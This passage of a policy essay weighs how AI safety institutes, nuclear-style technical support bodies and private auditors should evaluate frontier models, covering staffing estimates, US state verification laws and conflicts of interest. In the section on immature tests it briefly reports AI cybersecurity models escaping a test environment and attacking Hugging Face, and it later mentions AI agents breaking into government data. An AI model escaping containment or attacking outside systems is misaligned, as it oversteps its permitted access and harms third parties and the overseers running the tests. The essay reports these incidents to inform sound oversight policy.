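So the US government has shown that it can hold back a model, but outsiders cannot compare its decisions with the technical advice behind them.

### Should the experts sit inside the regulator?

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) proposes adapting the model of the expert agencies that oversee aviation and nuclear power to AI. It calls for consolidated authority, licensing, compulsory disclosures about training data and models, the ability to intervene quickly, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. Hatz reports that the paper stresses deep technical expertise within the regulator, with private audits as a complement. That arrangement resembles the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or France's ASNR since the merger, more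 than the old pairing of ASN and IRSN.

They start from the premise that nobody can directly audit a deep learning system against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training, not from a design an inspector can read. If so, an AI regulator cannot rely on checklists and needs people who can interpret ambiguous evidence at short notice. That favours having experts close to the decision. But ambiguous evidence also makes competent experts more likely to disagree, and outsiders are more likely to hear about it when the experts can publish under their own names.

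The EU's early experience shows a practical risk of combining the roles. More than 104 days after its launch in May 2024, the AI Office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The British institute published its first progress report 81 days after its founding, and had already hired experienced researchers by then. The Centre for Future Generations suggested that the AI Office might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new institution, the opposite of what France did with IRSN. However, the delay may have had more to do with the Commission's recruitment than with the combination of roles, and it is weak evidence about the office today.

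For the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something very close to a TSO. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers' money.

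But they would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. GRS has a similar weakness in its relationship with the German environment ministry. Such an assessor could catch technical errors but might be less willing to contradict its sponsor in public.

Britain has no dedicated AI regulator for its institute to join or advise. The institute is part of a government department, so it has less formal independence than IRSN had as a separate public institute. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in a 2024 workshop discussed coordination with regulators as one possible role for AISIs. If Britain creates a regulator, it will have to choose whether to merge the institute into it or keep the institute as a separate adviser.

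### Does a nuclear comparison fit AI at all?

Some experts reject nuclear models for AI altogether. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a 2023 paper from the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis argue against proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. Nuclear weapons require special materials that are hard to make and leave measurable traces, so inspectors can detect secret work and governments can restrict supplies. AI, by contrast, is general-purpose software that many people can copy and use. They also saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI posed a catastrophic risk.

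The argument about materials is strong against copying the IAEA's inspections, but it has less force against TSOs. A TSO examines a known product from a known company, as AISIs mostly do, rather than searching for hidden uranium. One alternative that Afina and Lewis recommend, the EU's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and feed, is itself a technical body that supports public authorities.

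The ease of copying AI models matters once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A regulator can order a reactor to shut down, but nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model. Advice that arrives after the release is too late to prevent it, but can still help others prepare.

Hatz replies more generally that an analogy can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it is informative to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is true, but it would justify almost any comparison, because nearly all of them turn up some difference. The TSO comparison is useful to the extent that it identifies specific things AISIs lack, such as guaranteed access and a decision-maker who has to respond to their advice. Hatz also warns that AI may change faster than researchers can study the relevant precedent.

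### Immature tests and short deadlines

Even an AISI backed by a regulator could offer less than a TSO, because the science of AI evaluation is young. In 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* judged the science too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe. IRSN could compare a calculated temperature with an established limit for fuel cladding, while the institute was still working out which capabilities should count as too dangerous and which test results would show that a model had them.

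A low score may also mean the testers did not try hard enough. Users can improve a model's performance by changing the instructions, training it further or connecting it to other software. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A TSO can usually deal with uncertainty by adding a safety margin to a physical quantity, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model's hacking ability.

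Testing AI models can also be dangerous. CEPA reports that OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a test environment in 2026, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Reactor simulations carry no comparable risk, so an AISI needs containment measures that a TSO does not need for its simulations.

Time is the other constraint. In 2024 the British institute described three levels of testing. Quick automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. More thorough tests took another one to two weeks. The most demanding tests, which used expert testers and sometimes included trials with human participants, took several weeks. A model that needed all three in sequence could easily use up the 30 days in the American framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes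 that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

IRSN gave its opinion on the broken-pipe scenario nine months after EDF found the first cracks. EDF had shut down the affected reactors for examination and repair, so the experts could take that time while those reactors were offline. If an AISI needs more time than its agreement with a developer allows, it has to ask the developer to wait.

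## Should public or private bodies run AI evaluations?

Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run the AI evaluations that need deep access to a model or could reveal dangerous information. Private auditors can do most of the rest if a public body supervises them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reached roughly this answer by comparing nine auditing regimes. The answer is sensible, but the study's support for it is weaker than its numbers make it appear. The American states that legislated on AI evaluation in 2026 turned mainly to private evaluators, and the two most developed laws let the company being evaluated choose and pay them.

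An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks more widely whether a developer's models, security or management meet set requirements. Stein and colleagues use "audit" for both.

### What the nine regimes suggest

Eight of the regimes are American and cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, the power grid and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. The nuclear case concerns only the cybersecurity of US plants, so it provides no direct evidence about reactor safety or TSOs such as GRS.

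For each regime, Stein and colleagues recorded who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They also rated how critical the audits were, using four factors:

- **Possible harm to third parties**, based on the British government's register of national risks.
- **Uncertainty about the risk**, based on the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.
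- **Cost of verification**, based on how invasive the tests are. An experiment in real conditions counts as more costly than a simulation.
- **Sensitivity of the information**, based on government rules about who may see it.

Public bodies did more of the work in highly critical industries dominated by a few firms. In aviation, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity and online platforms, they took part in all three stages. For radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings and the power grid, they mostly set standards and left the checking to others.

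Private auditors do much of the work on the power grid, which makes it an exception to the idea that dangerous industries need public auditors. The study rates a grid failure as potentially catastrophic and information about the grid's defences as highly sensitive. But it also rates the risks as better understood than in the nuclear case and the tests as cheaper, which may explain the large private role.

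### From criticality to an auditor

The study turns these patterns into three steps for choosing an auditor. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an expert appointed by one should do it. The second is to ask who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. This matters more when the audit is less critical, and a large number of audits favours private firms. The third is to use these answers to choose between a public body, a publicly appointed expert, an auditor chosen by the company, and the company's own staff.

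Whether a public or private body should run an AI evaluation depends largely on the access the test needs. In a black-box test, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access also shows part of the model's internal workings, and white-box access shows all of them. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in grey- and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and black-box tests such as standard benchmarks to a private market. A public body would accredit the auditors and penalize poor work.

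Black-box tests can produce results as sensitive as any from a white-box test. For example, a biologist who questions a model through its ordinary interface might get a workable route to a weapon. By the study's own logic, a public body or its appointee should run such tests too.

A bigger limitation, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that the study describes who audits but does not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime will tend to work if its auditors' characteristics suit the industry, so their recommendations can still draw on regimes that failed. For example, the study rates the potential harm of credit ratings to third parties as low, but inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

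Some of the study's measures are also weak. For example, it treats long international standards as a sign of uncertainty, but they could equally be a sign that experts understand a risk well.

The study's scores also leave open how critical AI is. On a scale from 1 to 3 that also covers market concentration, specialist skills and public attention, nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66 and credit ratings score 1.5, while AI scores from 1.7 to 2.86. The case for public testing therefore depends on judging that AI belongs near the top of its range.

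Events since 2024 make that judgement easier to defend. The study gave AI a low provisional rating for sensitivity because few rules then restricted information about models, but the US government now keeps its threshold for hacking ability classified. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents broke into government data and leaked user information.

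### How many staff would a public body need?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States could need hundreds of auditing staff for AI. For each industry they studied, they divided the number of public auditing staff by the industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024.

The staffing estimate for AI depends heavily on which industry is used for comparison. The count for nuclear cybersecurity is about 36 staff, or 66.67 per billion dollars of revenue, which scales up to roughly 1,670 for AI. Medical devices have 1,207 staff but a much larger market, so the ratio is only 6.54 per billion, which gives about 160 for AI.

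The nuclear figure implies a revenue base of about $0.54 billion (36 divided by 66.67), but the study's appendix puts the base at $0.36 billion. Using the appendix's number would raise the result to 2,500 staff, above the study's range of 1,250 to 2,000. The $0.36 billion is also an estimate of the market for cybersecurity at US nuclear plants, which is much less than the plants earn from selling electricity, whereas the AI figure covers the whole industry.

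Even the figure of 36 staff is doubtful. The study assumes that 108 posts at the US nuclear regulator are spread equally over a list of duties, then counts 12 each for cybersecurity, checking that workers are fit for duty, and mock attacks on plants. Only the cybersecurity posts clearly belong in the total.

The table shows how much these choices matter. Its last column applies the same ratios to an AI industry with $100 billion in revenue, a figure chosen for illustration.

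| Basis for the estimate | Staff per $1 billion | AI staff at $25 billion | AI staff at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity, the study's ratio | 66.67 | 1,670 | 6,670 |
| The same, with the appendix's revenue figure | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| The same, counting only the 12 cybersecurity posts | 33 | 830 | 3,330 |
| Aviation | 28.92 | 720 | 2,890 |
| Medical devices | 6.54 | 160 | 650 |

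Whichever row is used, the method requires four times as many auditors when revenue quadruples, even if developers release no more models. Stein and colleagues themselves warn that an industry's size may not match its demand for audits.

The study's second estimate is based on the effort needed to audit one model, as judged by eleven experts from AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profits. They thought an automated benchmark would take one to three people one week. If AI's risks prove high, they thought the four most demanding tests would each take 10 to 100 people one month. These tests are expert attempts to draw out dangerous knowledge, tests of the model's abilities and tendencies when it has added tools, studies of how people interact with it, and assessments of its wider effects on society.

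The four tests together would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. Stein and colleagues assume a market of six developers, and Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading developers' releases at about two months. If each of the six developers released a model every two months, they would produce 36 models a year, and testing them all would occupy roughly 120 to 1,200 people full-time.

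That range is still very wide, and minor updates would not need every test. But a government can count the inputs used to calculate it, and revise them as tests become cheaper. Britain's institute, with just over 100 technical staff, is near the bottom of the range.

### The private route in 2026

Several American states are trying to build a private market for this work through independent verification organizations (IVOs), non-government bodies that the state licenses or designates to check AI systems. Fathom, which promotes the idea, says in a press release that the government would set safety outcomes, licensed experts would verify them, and companies would opt in for the benefits.

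California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO), but no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit without treating it as conclusive. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. Dropping this presumption stopped private certifiers from giving their clients this legal protection, but it also left developers with less reason to hire them.

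From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require an independent audit every year for developers that build the largest models and have revenues above $500 million. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), which are small sums for companies of this size.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the Act, which includes following its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that this means auditing companies against their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could pass. The law therefore mainly creates governance audits, the kind that Stein and colleagues would leave to private firms, and does not replace testing the models.

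In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges before models are released. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

| | California's SB 813 | Illinois's SB 315 | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer |
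| Who pays | The company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer, where it commissions the work |
| Access | No right of access | All materials reasonably needed, under the developer's security rules | Broad access promised, on the developer's terms |
| Publication | No duty to publish audits; IVOs report yearly on their methods | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | In dispute |

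Under the Illinois Act, developers can make auditors read documents on site and forbid them to take notes. The Act does not specify whether the "materials" developers must provide include the model itself. The embedded evaluators may see more, but the developer can presumably end the arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues report that the two sides were already arguing over publication by October, and they say Anthropic's promise of enough access to evaluate risks meaningfully is too vague.

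Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification bodies for a smaller pilot, which the policy institute IMRP will evaluate, according to the state Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). Companies can volunteer for verification, and those that pass gain some support for their defence in civil cases. The analysis's summary of the pilot mentions no rules on payment, access or publication.

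Two federal proposals, neither of which is law, would license IVOs. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months. Licensing would keep out unqualified evaluators, but it would not by itself stop a developer from hiring the most lenient qualified one. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license IVOs to audit the most advanced models twice a year. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct.

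### The trouble with choosing your own evaluator

Private firms can pay market salaries, hire quickly and expand when several developers release models at once. Competition may also lead them to invent better tests. Private auditors may be the only practical option when there are too many products for a public body to check, as with radio devices.

The main worry is that an evaluator depends on the company it evaluates for its next contract. Banks had the same kind of power over credit rating agencies before 2008. Kalkar and colleagues explain that if one agency refused a bank's securities the top rating, the bank could go to another. California and Illinois forbid payment that depends on the result of an audit, but a developer can still decline to hire a strict auditor again.

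Developers can also limit what evaluators see and how long they have. Kalkar and colleagues cite a study of IVOs for Virginia by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, who call an evaluation limited in this way "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

The few people with the skills to evaluate AI systems often share employers, friends and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. Public institutes recruit from much the same group, so moving evaluations into government would reduce financial conflicts of interest more than social ones.

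#### Separating payment from choice

Developers can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay into a common fund. A public or independent body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign them. Evaluators would bid with a written test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. It would pay evaluators as they completed each stage of work, whatever they found. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

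Under the proposal, an arbitrator would also settle disputes over what access a developer must provide. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not earn a pass by withholding information. They would publish the scope, result and limits of every evaluation, and could not sell a developer advice on fixing the problems they had found.

Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, a field that would gain from compulsory fees. Some of their precedents also support only the compulsory fees, not the rest of the plan. American companies pay fees to fund the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose those auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help pay for reviews by the Food and Drug Administration, which is a public body.

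Britain's financial regulator is a closer match because it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. German nuclear authorities do much the same with the TÜVs. Both examples show that a public body can practically appoint the reviewer while the firm pays, but they don't prove that this produces better findings.

Illinois law already lets the state charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could extend that charge to pay for audits and have a state body assign the auditors.

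Stein and colleagues also consider publicly appointed experts, as well as public bodies, suitable for critical tests. However, they warn that many such experts have conflicts of interest, often because they also work as consultants. For the most sensitive tests, it therefore matters more who appoints the evaluator and who guarantees access than whether the evaluator is a civil servant.

### Public bodies can fail too

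Governments often struggle to hire the people they need. In 2024, American deep-learning engineers earned $150,000 to $182,000 on average, more than specialists in any of the nine regimes that Stein and colleagues studied. Public salary caps make it hard for governments to compete, and the EU's AI Office was slow to fill even senior safety posts. Appointing outside experts under contracts agreed in advance would help with pay and with sudden increases in work.

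Political pressure is harder to guard against. A minister may prefer a mild report to help the country's AI companies succeed, or a harsh one during a dispute with a developer. A government can also cut an evaluator's budget or change what it tests. Publicly appointed private experts face some of the same pressure, since the government decides whether to use them again. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the body that approves evaluators from political shifts, but admit that political conflicts of interest are harder to spot than financial ones.

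As a safeguard, a second evaluator appointed by a different body could repeat some of the most important tests. This would cost more and expose sensitive details to more people, so it would probably suit only a few tests. Publishing the results with dangerous details removed would also make unwelcome findings harder to suppress.

The right division of work between public and private bodies is likely to change as tests mature. In aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies used their access to learn about the technology and write standard guidelines, and that private auditors could then take on more of the work. AI institutes could similarly run new and dangerous tests themselves, then hand them over to private auditors once the methods are settled. They would still need to run some tests regularly, or they would gradually lose the ability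 to judge private evaluators' work.
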